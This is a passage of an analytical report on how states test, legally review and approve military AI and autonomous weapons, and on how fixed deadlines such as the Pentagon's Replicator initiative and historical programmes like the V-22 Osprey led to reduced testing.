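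NATO's members decide for themselves what to test and field, so there is less to compare at the alliance level. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a NATO review board is developing a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO also helps choose some projects, though this happens well before anyone decides whether a machine is safe to try. Under a programme called UNITE-Brave, it evaluates proposals jointly with Ukraine. The first round of contracts is worth €10 million, shared equally between the two sides, according to NATO's technology agency, NCIA.

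Israel and China are too secretive for a similar comparison. Israel says it carries out legal reviews of new weapons, but most of what outsiders know about its AI targeting systems comes from journalists and human rights groups. China publishes too little about its trials for outsiders to tell who approves them or what evidence they require.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out these legal reviews. The United States and Israel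 have not joined but review weapons anyway.

The duty to review extends beyond weapons that fire by themselves. Buchan argues that software which helps people choose targets also needs a review, even if a human makes the final decision, but that software a military vessel uses only to navigate does not. On that view, an unarmed boat's collision-avoidance software would not need a review, but a program on the same boat that picked out targets for a missile crew would.

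Reviewers are lawyers, and they depend on other people's tests. The law requires attackers to distinguish between fighters and civilians, and a lawyer can't tell from a design document how well a machine does this. Autonomous weapons are harder to judge because the user can't determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike (International Committee of the Red Cross [ICRC], 2026).

The same test result can support a finding that a weapon is lawful to use in one place and unlawful in another. Suppose a weapon correctly identifies 95% of fighters and mistakes 2% of civilians for fighters. If testers show it 100 of each, it selects 95 fighters and two civilians as targets, so about 98% of its selections are right. In a town with 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, it would select 95 fighters and 198 civilians, so two-thirds of its selections would be wrong. A reviewer who sees only the 98%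 figure could approve a weapon that would be plainly unlawful to use in that town.

For this reason, a useful review approves a weapon for stated conditions. Buchan gives the example of an armed driverless vehicle that distinguishes well between soldiers and civilians at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist for commanders. Each condition has to come from a test, so the reviewer has no basis for permitting the vehicle's use at night if nobody has tested it then.

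Good test results may not settle whether a weapon is reliable, even in the conditions tested. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a neural network distinguishes targets so well, its success may be "more luck than judgement". This warning is a little too strong, since a long run of successes in varied conditions is good evidence even if nobody can explain it. But unexplained success gives a reviewer less reason to expect the same result when conditions change, and enemies will try to change them, for instance by disguising a school bus so that the software takes it for a military transport. Buchan suggests that reviewers who remain unsure could allow only defensive use, limit the weapon to predictable surroundings or require direct human control throughout.

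Lawyers disagree about how often to repeat a legal review. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that one review late in the purchasing process suits traditional weapons, but that reviewers of autonomous ones may have to revise their conclusions constantly. Buchan thinks a new review is necessary only after a material change, such as switching a program from defending its own network to attacking an enemy's. Making a drone lighter would not require one.

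Retraining falls between those examples, because it can leave a weapon's purpose the same while changing which people it misidentifies as fighters. Nobody can tell whether the change is material without testing the new version. Buchan's rule is therefore workable only if testers repeat their earlier tests after each retraining and send the results to the lawyers, because otherwise engineers will unknowingly decide the legal question of whether a change is material.

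A state that buys a weapon abroad must also carry out its own review. It can't rely on the manufacturer's assurances or on another country's approval, and Britain reviews even equipment that foreign forces already use. A drone that has done well in Ukraine may come with valuable data, but the buyer still has to consider whether its own forces would use it among more civilians or against different targets. Governments usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can seldom check whether they considered these differences.

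### Who decides, and who can object

The table covers decisions about trials and about entry into service, because the public documents often don't separate the two.

| Country | Who decides | Main evidence | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Programme, range and safety officials; senior officials for some weapons | Test results, hazard record and entrance criteria | Safety authorities; for Serious and High risks, the command responsible for the people exposed |
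| Britain | Trial and safety officials for each outing; higher approval for AI projects with greater ethical risk | Safety case, with tests inside and outside the operating envelope | Responsible AI Senior Officers, approval committees and legal advisers |
| Ukraine | Officials who issue test permits; the defence ministry for entry into service | Proving-ground trials, soldiers' advice and combat results | Soldiers can recommend changes; formal powers to stop a trial are unclear |
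| Australia | Defence officials at formal decision points | Test results and a legal review before service | Defence lawyers, whom officials must involve |
| Russia (Uran-9) | The defence ministry | Range trials, then use in Syria | A ministry researcher criticised the robot after its combat trial; earlier objections are not public |

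## Where fixed dates come from and the case for them

The people who judge whether a system is ready for a trial often can't choose the date. A budget, an election, a contest or a politician's speech can fix it before the test team knows what it will be testing. The best-documented example is Replicator, a Pentagon initiative that promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years. Two of the people behind its deadline have since published a long defence of it.

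The effect of a fixed date depends on what has to happen by then. If the date is for an experiment, the team has to try something and report the result, so it can meet the date even if the run fails or uses two boats instead of ten. If the date is for a demonstration, the team has to show the system working to leaders, buyers or the public, and a failed run is an embarrassment. If the date is for a delivery, the programme has to get equipment to soldiers, usually in a stated quantity. If the equipment isn't ready, the programme has to deliver less of it, deliver something unfinished or admit that it is late.

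### Why Replicator had a deadline

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, announced that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, described a planned force that included drone ships, aircraft and ground vehicles. The Pentagon called the systems "attritable", meaning cheap enough that a commander could accept losing them. It planned to spend about $1 billion over two years.

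*Move Fast and Scale*, a history published in June 2026 by Hicks and Aaron Sherman, who was her speechwriter, traces the deadline mainly to the budget. The Pentagon normally takes two years to plan a purchase, budget for it and get the money from Congress, and Hicks wanted results within that time. She also saw the five-year spending plan starting in fiscal 2025 as the Biden administration's last major chance to fund autonomy across the department. Congress would provide the money only if the technology looked mature and factories looked able to produce it, so Replicator had to make visible progress before that fiscal year began in October 2024.

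Hicks's team checked whether the deadline was feasible. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on emerging capabilities, reviewed existing programmes and prototypes with his staff. The team concluded that enough of them could mature within two years, and this analysis shaped the promise of "multiple thousands". But the check was rough and came before anyone had chosen a system, so the team could not use it to judge how much testing a particular boat or drone still needed.

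Hicks deliberately announced the date before choosing the systems. She and Sherman had watched officials dilute or delay other leaders' ideas, and they expected the same if the plan circulated widely before the announcement. Senior leaders across the department did agree to a charter for the group that would oversee the work, which provided for 18-month efforts, each aimed at one military problem. The charter did not mention that the first would concern drones. The public promise then made it hard for anyone to back out. Slashdot, relaying press reports, quoted Hicks as saying that the system needed "a hard target".

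The announcement was also meant for China. Hicks's team thought that publishing the aim and the timetable while keeping the details secret would help deter an attack. This gave officials another reason to meet the date, since publicly missing it could undo some of the deterrent effect.

According to Hicks and Sherman, the Pentagon usually takes one to two years to confirm what commanders need and choose equipment. Replicator's teams did this in about four months, and Hicks approved the first batch of systems in December 2023. Troops received the first deliveries in May 2024. In November the Pentagon announced a second batch, which put more emphasis on software that lets different kinds of drone work together.

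### What had arrived by August 2025

The deadline was set on the assumption that Congress would pass budgets roughly on time. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. The Pentagon solved part of the problem by moving money from programmes that were spending slowly.

When Hicks left office in January 2025, she said that Replicator was on track. Hicks and Sherman write that they "cannot say for sure" whether it met the target that August, and that if it did not, they cannot say why. They add that it may have met the target since.

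Other accounts point to a shortfall. T.S. Allen, who had directed the drone effort until earlier that summer, said at a public event a week before the deadline that his team had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left and had thousands more on contract (Brookings Institution, *Replicator and Beyond*, transcript, 2025). He counted that as "mission accomplished". DefenseScoop (2025) reported in September that the Pentagon had said little about what it had fielded. The Washington Times (2025) wrote in November that the exact number was classified but that the initiative seemed to have fielded only hundreds by the target date. The Congressional Research Service also put the figure in the hundreds, according to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft.

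These reports may not be independent, because Allen's remark was one of the few public statements available. He had also left before the deadline, while deliveries were continuing. Still, nobody in the Pentagon has published a larger figure for August 2025, and officials had every reason to if they could, so Replicator probably missed its target by a wide margin.

The published explanations for the delay are incomplete. Hicks and Sherman say that high winds and wildfires interrupted production at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade attack drone, but note that it was only one of several suppliers. Aditi Kumar, who helped run Replicator from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, told the Brookings audience that the promise of "multiple thousands" had led everyone to look for hardware first. Software turned out to be the harder problem. Allen's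 team spent about six months, a quarter of the time available, just gathering test data and other records that the military kept in separate places.

The deadline got drones to units that had none. Allen described an Army brigade that had no modern drones when its commander took over. A year later it had attack and reconnaissance drones from Replicator, and the commander said they were among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Delivering the drones by a fixed date, even unfinished, had helped show what needed work.

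Replicator's successors have since delivered much larger numbers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* reported in November 2026 that a new office had sent more than 25,000 systems to American forces in the Middle East that year. The office combines the Defense Innovation Unit with the groups that took over Replicator's two efforts, on drones and on defences against them. About 94% of the systems were counter-drone systems, while only about 1,300 were attack drones and just over 100 were uncrewed boats and submarines. A programme can meet a target for total deliveries by buying more of whatever is quickest to make, so a large total does not show that the harder systems are ready.

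### The case for deadlines

Hicks and Sherman first argue that a fixed date exposes obstruction. Many offices could block a Pentagon programme by refusing approval, but no single office's approval was enough for it to succeed. If there is no deadline, a form can sit on somebody's desk for six weeks without anyone missing a commitment. A deadline gives senior leaders a reason to ask where the form is. Hicks read a weekly written report on Replicator and chaired a quarterly meeting where the officials responsible for a delay had to face the people waiting for them.

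An earlier Pentagon effort gives this argument some support. In 2022 the department began removing internal obstacles for a few promising programmes that had fallen behind, and Hicks and Sherman say this brought them into service two to four years sooner on average. The estimate is the department's own, and leaders had picked those programmes because they looked likely to benefit. The effort shows that senior attention can save years, but not how much of the saving came from having a date.

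Their second argument is that many approvals can run at the same time. A military command, the Joint Staff and one of the armed services might each have to confirm that a drone meets a real need. If each takes three weeks, examining the case together instead of in turn cuts the total from nine weeks to three without reducing scrutiny. Replicator's teams sometimes settled such questions on a single secure call.

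This works when the checks do not depend on each other. A safety officer cannot set an exclusion distance until the testers have measured how far the boat travels after a stop command, even if both are on the same call. Parallel work also needs more coordination. Kumar said it required many handoffs between teams that had never dealt with each other before.

The third argument is that delay also causes deaths. Hicks and Sherman's best example is the MRAP, an armoured vehicle built to survive mines and roadside bombs. Robert Gates, then defense secretary, ordered thousands of them for Iraq and Afghanistan even though, by his account, no senior official supported a crash programme. Casualties among troops in MRAPs were about 75% lower than among troops in Humvees, the lighter vehicles used before.

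This argument can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 soldiers a month are dying in the old vehicles, and the new vehicle would prevent 15 of those deaths. Three more months of testing would then mean 45 more deaths. Suppose also that the extra testing would catch a possible flaw that would otherwise kill ten people a month for six months, or 60 in all. Waiting saves lives on balance only if the chance of the flaw is above 75%. For a vehicle made from familiar parts, the chance is far lower, so Gates was right to hurry.

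Before a war, if there is a 2% chance of fighting breaking out during the three months, the expected number of deaths from waiting falls from 45 to about one. A flaw can still kill people in training. Even if it killed only one person a month for six months, waiting would be the better choice once the chance of the flaw passed about 15%. Hicks would reply that the drones might prevent the war, so a peacetime delay would lead to more deaths than this estimate suggests. That may be true, but nobody can measure how much a three-month delay changes the chance of a war.

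Hicks and Sherman also concede that the MRAP is an imperfect precedent. It was a ready-made product that did not use emerging technology. GAO had attributed the programme's success partly to proven technology and minimal requirements, while a former MRAP programme manager credited steady support from senior leaders and an almost unlimited budget. The MRAP shows that a rushed purchase can save lives, but Replicator had a small budget and depended on new software, so the MRAP provides little evidence of how safely anyone can rush an autonomous swarm.

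### Parallel approvals and concurrency

Critics of fast purchasing often object to concurrency, which means producing or fielding a system before its design and testing are finished. In an August 2024 speech, Hicks denied that Replicator did this, saying that it ran approvals in parallel but was not "building fighter jets before the design is done".

The distinction is sound because running approvals in parallel does not change the test evidence, whereas concurrency leaves a programme with finished equipment that may need repair. If a factory makes 100 drones a month and testers find a wiring fault after five months, the programme has 500 drones to rewire. A software fault is cheaper to fix because one update can reach all 500, though the update still needs testing.

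Hicks's denial is more accurate for the approvals than for the initiative as a whole. She and Sherman note that some systems nominated for Replicator needed further hardware or software development. Kumar said that the Pentagon increased production of the Switchblade while it was still collecting lessons from Ukraine, intending to adapt the drone as it came off the production line. This mild form of concurrency was reasonable for a cheap drone that soldiers had already used in combat, but it would be much riskier for a boat that had never left sheltered water.

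GAO praised the MRAP programme for producing, testing and fielding vehicles at the same time. So concurrency is not always a mistake, and it is safer when a programme relies more on proven parts.

### The AI strategy of January 2026

The Trump administration has extended fixed dates to much of the Pentagon's AI work. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set up seven "pace-setting projects". Three concern fighting: Swarm Forge, for finding new ways to use AI-enabled weapons; Agent Network, for helping commanders plan and make decisions; and Ender's Foundry, for building simulations. Two more are for intelligence work, and the other two are for office work and general use.

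Each project has a single leader, who must demonstrate progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. The organisations due to take over the projects had to give a first demonstration with their own users within six months, by 9 July. Every armed service, regional command and defence agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the same pattern. The Pentagon's chief AI office ranks this wider group by speed and impact.

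Monthly demonstrations could help project teams learn, because problems reach senior officials within weeks. The memorandum mentions learning faster from failure and asks the AI office to set criteria for sound experiments. But the officials who watch the demonstrations also have great influence over a project's future. A project leader whose system fails in March has to show them something better in April, and may choose an easier task.

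A project can meet such a date with software that is useless at first, as Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon AI effort, did. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, says that Maven began in April 2017 with instructions to field AI by the end of the year. The team met the deadline by sending software to Somalia that identified objects in drone video. The special forces there found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong. By 2022, Maven was helping the Army pass dozens of possible targets a day to Ukraine.

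The deadline gave Maven's developers the contact with real users that they needed, and gave it to them sooner. But the news in December 2017 that Maven had met its deadline did not show whether the software worked. The early failure did little harm because users could switch the software off and carry on as before, an option that people near a runaway boat may not have.

The memorandum also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, alongside slow contracting and hiring, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Many of the Pentagon's test requirements come from its own manuals rather than from law, so the board may be able to waive many of them. The memorandum says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but it does not define alignment.

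Hegseth repeated the point in a speech at SpaceX headquarters, saying that barriers in several areas, including test and evaluation, "are now treated as operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). His counter-drone memo of September 2026 later applied the same idea to approvals. But holding back a boat because its stop command failed in a test also causes a delay, and officials who treat every delay as a risk need some other way to tell necessary delays from needless ones.

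Software updates will make this harder. The same memorandum calls for the military to have the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. Testers would then have about a month to repeat the tests that each new model makes outdated.

### What the projects had shown by July

Few results from the first six months are public. The clearest is from a Swarm Forge demonstration at Camp Blanding in Florida in January. According to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for defence contractors, troops sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, towards a column of inflatable tanks. Officials called it the first such armed drone swarm on American soil. The Pentagon planned a second event, Crucible 2, at the same camp for June.

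Four drones make a very small swarm. At the Brookings event, Kumar put the important threshold at about 30 drones, above which the technology becomes much more complex. Inflatable tanks also don't move, hide or jam radio signals. The demonstration showed that troops could fly several armed drones together on a range, which is a reasonable first step. It took place in the same month as the memorandum, so the new timetable can't have contributed much to it.

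The Pentagon has also described Agent Network publicly. According to ExecutiveGov, the system uses AI agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders. The description does not include how often those options are good. A third project, GenAI.mil, gives military staff access to commercial chatbots. Hegseth announced it in December 2025, so it was already running when the six months began.

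### Budgets, elections and investors

Budgets create schedule pressure even when nobody announces a deadline. Replicator got some of its early money from programmes that were spending theirs too slowly. This was a sensible use of idle funds, but it gives other managers a reason to keep spending on schedule. If a team postpones a sea trial by four months to find a fault, it also delays spending, and officials in Washington may conclude that the programme has money to spare.

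The Pentagon handled the deadline better in Replicator's second effort, which concerned defences against small drones. Axios reported in September 2024 that the department expected better protection within two years of receiving the funding. If the first effort's two years had also started with its funding, when Congress passed the 2024 budget in March 2024, its deadline would have been March 2026 instead of August 2025.

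Officials set dates around elections because they want results while they are still in office. Hicks left the Pentagon less than 17 months after announcing Replicator, so even the early end of her 18-to-24-month range fell after her departure. She avoided the common fault of choosing a date to suit her term and then looking for a technical reason. But other people had to deliver on her promise, and she was no longer in office to explain the result.

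New administrations set their own dates. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reported that it should be operational by 1 October 2027. That date is convenient for budgeting because it is the first day of the US government's fiscal year.

Secrecy makes political dates hard to judge afterwards. Hicks and Sherman think Replicator's example may have influenced the Pentagon's current caution in discussing Golden Dome, its planned missile shield for the United States. The Pentagon has good reasons to hide a missile defence system's weaknesses from an enemy, but the same secrecy can prevent the public from learning whether a project met its date, or what officials had to leave out to meet it.

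Private investors add a different pressure. Many of Replicator's suppliers were young, venture-backed companies that had to show progress before they could raise more money. Hicks and Sherman say that the secrecy bothered these companies more than it bothered traditional defence firms, and that many wanted to publicise their part in the initiative. A successful public demonstration can help such a company more than a month of private testing that finds ten faults, because investors see only the demonstration.

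### Contests on a timetable

The $1.1 billion Drone Dominance programme uses contests to choose suppliers for hundreds of thousands of small attack drones. Shephard Media's *February Drone Digest* reported that 25 companies entered the first contest, called the Gauntlet, in February 2026. Military operators flew and assessed the drones, and the Pentagon planned to place $150 million of prototype orders in March.

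One order can transform a company. Swarm Defense Technologies, which began making drones in 2021 and used to supply them for light shows, won an order worth at least $25 million for 4,000 attack drones, or about $6,250 each including munitions, according to Shephard Media's *The new generation of defence companies emerging from the US UAV boom*. A company with so much at stake is unlikely to skip a trial because its engineers want another month to prepare.

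Regular contests are still better than a single one. MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* reported the winners of the second Gauntlet in September 2026. The third should follow about six months later and the fourth six months after that, with an extra event in October for drones that drop bombs. A company that misses one contest can enter the next, so it has less reason to fly a drone it doesn't trust. Waiting is harder for a start-up that would run out of money before the next contest.

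The contests also combine dates for trials, sales demonstrations and deliveries. Operators learn from flying the drones, companies try to impress buyers, and the winners then have to deliver thousands of drones. The second Gauntlet's winners will share orders for 60,000. Winning on a few flights justifies a larger trial of a drone, but orders this big could fill units with it before anyone knows how often it fails.

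The Army had a separate deadline under the same programme to equip every squad with attack drones by the end of September 2026. Two weeks before that date, it had fielded 10,000 and was fielding another 30,000, enough for every squad. Colonel Gregory Merkl, who runs the Army's part of the programme, said that training was behind. Platoons, which contain several squads, could operate the drones, but the Army still had to qualify pilots in the squads themselves. They also needed practice against jamming, and the Army was still working with the civil aviation authorities and others on how to provide it safely at their home bases.

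## How a fixed date changes what is tested

A team that can't move a date often changes the tests instead. It can run fewer of them, leave out the hard ones, use a simulator in place of a trial, or install a late fix without repeating earlier tests. The best evidence comes from older American weapons, because auditors and accident investigators have published so much about them. None of those weapons used machine learning, so they resemble AI systems only in some respects.

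### The Osprey crash at Marana

The V-22 Osprey is a crewed aircraft with a large rotor at each wingtip. It takes off like a helicopter, then tilts the rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. On the night of 8 April 2000, an Osprey crashed during an operational test at Marana, Arizona, killing all 19 Marines on board.

The aircraft was the second of two coming in to land together. According to the official account in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000), the co-pilot of the lead aircraft dropped something and spent about 25 seconds trying to retrieve it, so the pair started down late. They began their final approach 2,000 feet too high, with an unexpected tailwind. The lead pilot descended steeply instead of going round again, and the second crew tried to keep up.

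A helicopter that sinks fast with little forward speed can descend into the air its rotor is pushing down. The rotor then loses lift, and adding power makes the loss worse. Pilots call this vortex ring state. An ordinary helicopter in this state usually hits the ground hard but upright. The Osprey's rotors are side by side, so one can lose lift while the other keeps it, and the aircraft rolls over. Investigators concluded this was the most likely cause of the crash at Marana. According to the Panel to Review the V-22 Program, an independent group that reported to the defense secretary in 2001, the aircraft was at about 300 feet when its crew lost control. It was flying at 40 knots and sinking at more than 2,000 feet a minute. The flight manual warned pilots not to descend faster than 800 feet a minute at such low speeds.

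The programme had cut its tests of this kind of descent. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), the original plan for testing the aircraft's handling had 103 test conditions, including some to investigate vortex ring state. Managers reduced the number to 49 for "cost and schedule recovery", and test pilots flew only 33.

The Osprey is a useful comparison for an autonomous boat because either machine can behave well in almost all of its operating envelope and very badly in one small part, which testers have to search for. The comparison is limited because the Osprey had pilots, and the airflow around a rotor does not change when engineers update the software.

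### Less time and easier tests

Testing comes last, so delays in earlier work reduce the time left for it. Suppose a programme allows 12 months to develop a boat's software and four months to test it. If development takes three months longer than planned, a 25% overrun, and the trial date stays the same, only one month is left for testing, a 75% cut.

The Osprey's main series of development flights began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule, partly because the aircraft needed modifications and a lot of unplanned maintenance. Managers tried to catch up by running tests in parallel, extending flying and stretching the intervals between maintenance. They also removed tests. About a decade earlier, GAO had warned that the programme's "high concurrency" made it impossible to know whether the aircraft would be ready for production on time.

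Time to fix faults matters as much as time to find them. DOT&E's *FY 2011 Annual Report* found that half of the programmes that had scheduled time for corrections met their reliability targets, compared with 22% of those that had not. Some of that difference may be due to better management in general, since managers who schedule time for corrections probably plan other things well too.

A late programme rarely drops tests at random. In the Osprey's reduced test plan, the 16 conditions that nobody flew were at 0, 40 and 80 knots with a heavy aircraft. The Osprey at Marana was flying at about 40 knots with 15 passengers, although it may not have been as heavy as those tests required. A manager could have accurately reported that pilots had flown a third of the original conditions, but this would have overstated how much anyone knew about slow flight with a heavy load.

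GAO found that managers across the Pentagon tended to postpone difficult tests and limit open discussion of the results, because a failed test could make a programme look less attractive and expose it to budget cuts. The V-22 panel thought that Pentagon testing had become "largely a report card" for deciding which programmes to cut, and that engineers no longer did enough testing simply to explore a design.

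A short test period can also leave a hard condition untested by chance. If fog occurs on one day in 20, a team with 20 days at sea has a 64% chance of meeting it at least once, while a team with five days has a 23% chance. The team may have included fog in its test plan and still reach the readiness review without having tested the system in fog.

Waivers had a similar effect on the Osprey's operational test. The programme asked for 21, including one for unreliable equipment and false alarms, 11 for serious deficiencies that testers had already found, and nine for requirements the aircraft couldn't yet meet. Operational testers therefore could not fly the aircraft in icing conditions or practise air combat manoeuvres. The Navy's inspection board let the test begin with 40 serious deficiencies open, provided the programme had an approved plan to resolve them. A Department of Defense audit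 noted that the Navy's test team had classed the waived items as major, whether or not other Navy officials agreed.

The programme also changed its test criteria. In 1999, a revised test plan cut the main questions about the Osprey's effectiveness from seven to four, dropping amphibious operations among others. The permitted short take-off run on land rose from 500 feet to 3,000. GAO doesn't attribute these particular changes to the schedule, and some may have corrected unrealistic requirements. But passing the revised tests showed less about the aircraft than passing the original ones would have.

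### Simulation in place of trials

Managers of the Osprey programme proposed using flight simulators to reduce the number of crewed flights. Test pilots used the simulator to show that the aircraft could go from level flight to sinking at 3,000 feet a minute within three seconds, but the Navy's testers found that the simulator did not reproduce the loss of control that occurs in such a fast descent.

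A deadline that removes flights in dangerous conditions also removes the measurements that engineers would need to simulate those conditions.

The Osprey's second fatal crash of 2000, which killed four Marines in North Carolina on 11 December, more closely resembles the failures that worry testers of AI. A wire had rubbed through a hydraulic line, which made the controls on one side sluggish. The crew then repeatedly reset the flight control system, and a software fault made the aircraft uncontrollable. According to the panel, neither failure alone would necessarily have caused a crash.

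The software fault had gone unnoticed for more than four years of laboratory tests and flights. Boeing, which led development of the flight controls, had not run the software with that hydraulic failure. When it validated the software in 1996, it checked a range of failures only by analysis. After the crash, the company improved its test equipment and began running those failures and the emergency procedures with a pilot at the controls.

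Unlike a neural network, the Osprey's software was a set of rules that engineers could read, and they still missed the fault.

### Late fixes

Suppose engineers find a steering fault on Monday and finish repairing it on Wednesday evening, with visitors coming on Friday. A full set of regression tests takes one night in the simulator and three days at sea, so they only have time for the simulator tests. They are then tempted to treat those tests as the full set.

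Most repairs do no harm, so skipping these tests usually seems to work, but the risk adds up. If each repair has a 5% chance of breaking something else, a programme that makes eight repairs in the last month has a 34% chance of introducing at least one new fault. The chance per change could be higher for retrained models.

The U.S. Army's Patriot air-defence system is a more encouraging example. According to DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), operational tests in 2002 and combat in Iraq in 2003 exposed faults in the system. The Army then changed the software and ran an operational test of each major new version. Meanwhile, it kept buying missiles in two-year batches without the formal decision on full-rate production, which was running at least 15 years late. Patriot's software is highly automated, so the practice should carry over to autonomous weapons, although weekly updates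 would need much quicker tests.

### The Sergeant York demonstration

The Sergeant York was an American anti-aircraft gun of the early 1980s, with two 40 mm cannons in a turret on a tank chassis. A radar and a computer picked out aircraft, ranked them and aimed the guns. Of the weapons in this section, it had the job closest to a modern AI system's, but its computer followed fixed rules.

The best-known failure of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun was at a demonstration for American and British officers in early 1982. In the usual account, the turret swung towards the visitors' stand and they dived for cover. Technicians worked on the gun, which then fired into the ground well short of its target. An employee of the manufacturer, Ford Aerospace, reportedly blamed water that got into the electronics when the vehicle was washed for the demonstration.

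This story comes from press reports, and later retellings have combined it with another, in which the gun fired at a latrine. In the better-supported version of the latrine story, the radar apparently registered a building's ventilation fan as a possible target during a separate test, but the gun does not seem to have fired at it. The mistake is understandable because the radar was designed to detect moving blades.

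Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York in August 1985 because operational tests had shown too little improvement over existing weapons to justify the cost. By then the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion on the programme, and the Army had already bought dozens of guns.

No good public evidence shows that a deadline caused the 1982 malfunction. If the washing explanation is right, though, preparing the gun for visitors caused the fault. The more serious error was seating people where the guns could point at them. A mechanical stop limiting the turret's movement would have protected the visitors whatever the computer did.

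Most demonstrations go better than this one because organisers script them, choosing the weather, route and target and having the crew rehearse. They may also get several attempts. A system that works 60% of the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and a company can release only the film of the attempt that worked. Scripting is sensible for safety, especially near visitors, but it does harm when the programme later counts the scripted run as evidence of performance in ordinary use, or when rehearsals take up weeks the team had set aside for finding faults.

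### When good luck looks like safety

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The shuttle returned each time, and engineers gradually came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. In Vaughan's account, each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before, and pressure to keep launching had become part of how people judged what was normal. She did not think managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

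Something similar seems to have happened with the Osprey's descent limit. At the 2000 briefing, Lieutenant General Fred McCorkle, the head of Marine Corps aviation, told reporters that pilots had spoken of descending without trouble at 1,200 feet a minute, 50% faster than the manual allowed. Shortly before the crash at Marana, the crew had descended at more than 3,700 feet a minute and then pulled up into a climb. McCorkle thought the aircraft's power might have lulled the pilot. But the aircraft still had plenty of forward speed when it pulled out of that descent, so the recovery was no evidence that the crew could do the same at 40 knots.

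There had been other warnings. Pilots told the V-22 panel that on at least two occasions during the operational test, their aircraft had rolled sharply without a command while flying in formation, but they had not filed hazard reports. In February 2000, ten months before the North Carolina crash, an Osprey had a similar hydraulic failure just after take-off. The pilot landed it back on the runway, mechanics replaced the line, and the aircraft returned to service. He had been too close to the ground to reset the flight controls, so he never triggered the software fault.

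After the Marana crash, test pilots deliberately tried to enter vortex ring state. In 57 test events they fully entered it seven times, always below 40 knots and at descent rates between 2,600 and 3,900 feet a minute. The earlier descents at 1,200 feet a minute were probably well below the dangerous rates, but nobody knew that at the time. Even a hundred safe descents at 1,200 feet a minute would have been poor evidence about the safety of descending at 2,000, because the airflow changes abruptly at some higher rate.

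A deadline makes this kind of mistake more likely because investigating an event that hurt nobody can take days. A team testing an autonomous boat might see it turn the wrong way three times in empty water and decide that the fault is harmless, even though the same turn could cause a collision near other boats.

### Missile defences by 2004

In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to start fielding defences against long-range missiles in 2004. Less than a week earlier, an interceptor had missed its target in a test because the part designed to hit the enemy warhead did not separate from its rocket. The Pentagon put the first interceptor into a silo in Alaska in July 2004 and added more that year, without having attempted another interception.

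In the next two attempts, in December 2004 and February 2005, neither interceptor left the ground. A software check stopped the first, and a fault in the launch equipment stopped the second. The system finally hit a target in September 2006.

Because the date was fixed, the Pentagon reversed the usual order and installed the interceptors before finding out whether they would launch. The United States had no other defence against a long-range missile from North Korea, and officials argued that a limited system could improve after it was in place. That argument is reasonable if leaders know how limited the system is, but leaders who overestimate it may take risks in a crisis that they would otherwise avoid.

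Missile defence, like military AI, depends on software and has to act fast, but the two differ in the price of a test. An interception attempt cost around $100 million, so the Pentagon could afford only a few. There is much less excuse for fielding $50,000 boats before testing them, even under a politically set deadline like Replicator's.

### Studies of many programmes

Programme managers often complain that testing itself causes delays. In 2011 two parts of the Pentagon examined the complaint. Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, had a team review 40 programmes with significant delays. In a memo signed on 3 June, Carter and J. Michael Gilmore, the head of DOT&E, said that problems discovered in testing had delayed 37 of them (quoted in *DoD testers not to blame for delays*, 2011). These problems caused much longer delays than the testing did. Military Periscope (2011)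 reported that only seven programmes had delays related to the testing itself.

DOT&E did its own study of 67 programmes, published as *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2011). It began with 41 delayed programmes, then added others whose costs had grown enough to trigger a report to Congress under the Nunn-McCurdy law. Testing alone delayed only one programme, because the Army had deployed the unit that was supposed to take part in the test. In 2014 DOT&E expanded the study to 115 programmes. The categories in the table overlap because most programmes had several causes of delay.

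| Study | Programmes | Problems found in testing | Trouble conducting tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter's team, 2011 | 40 | 37 (93%) | 7 (18%) |
| DOT&E, 2011 | 67 | 56 (84%) | 8 (12%) |
| DOT&E, 2014 | 115 | 87 (76%) | 26 (23%) |

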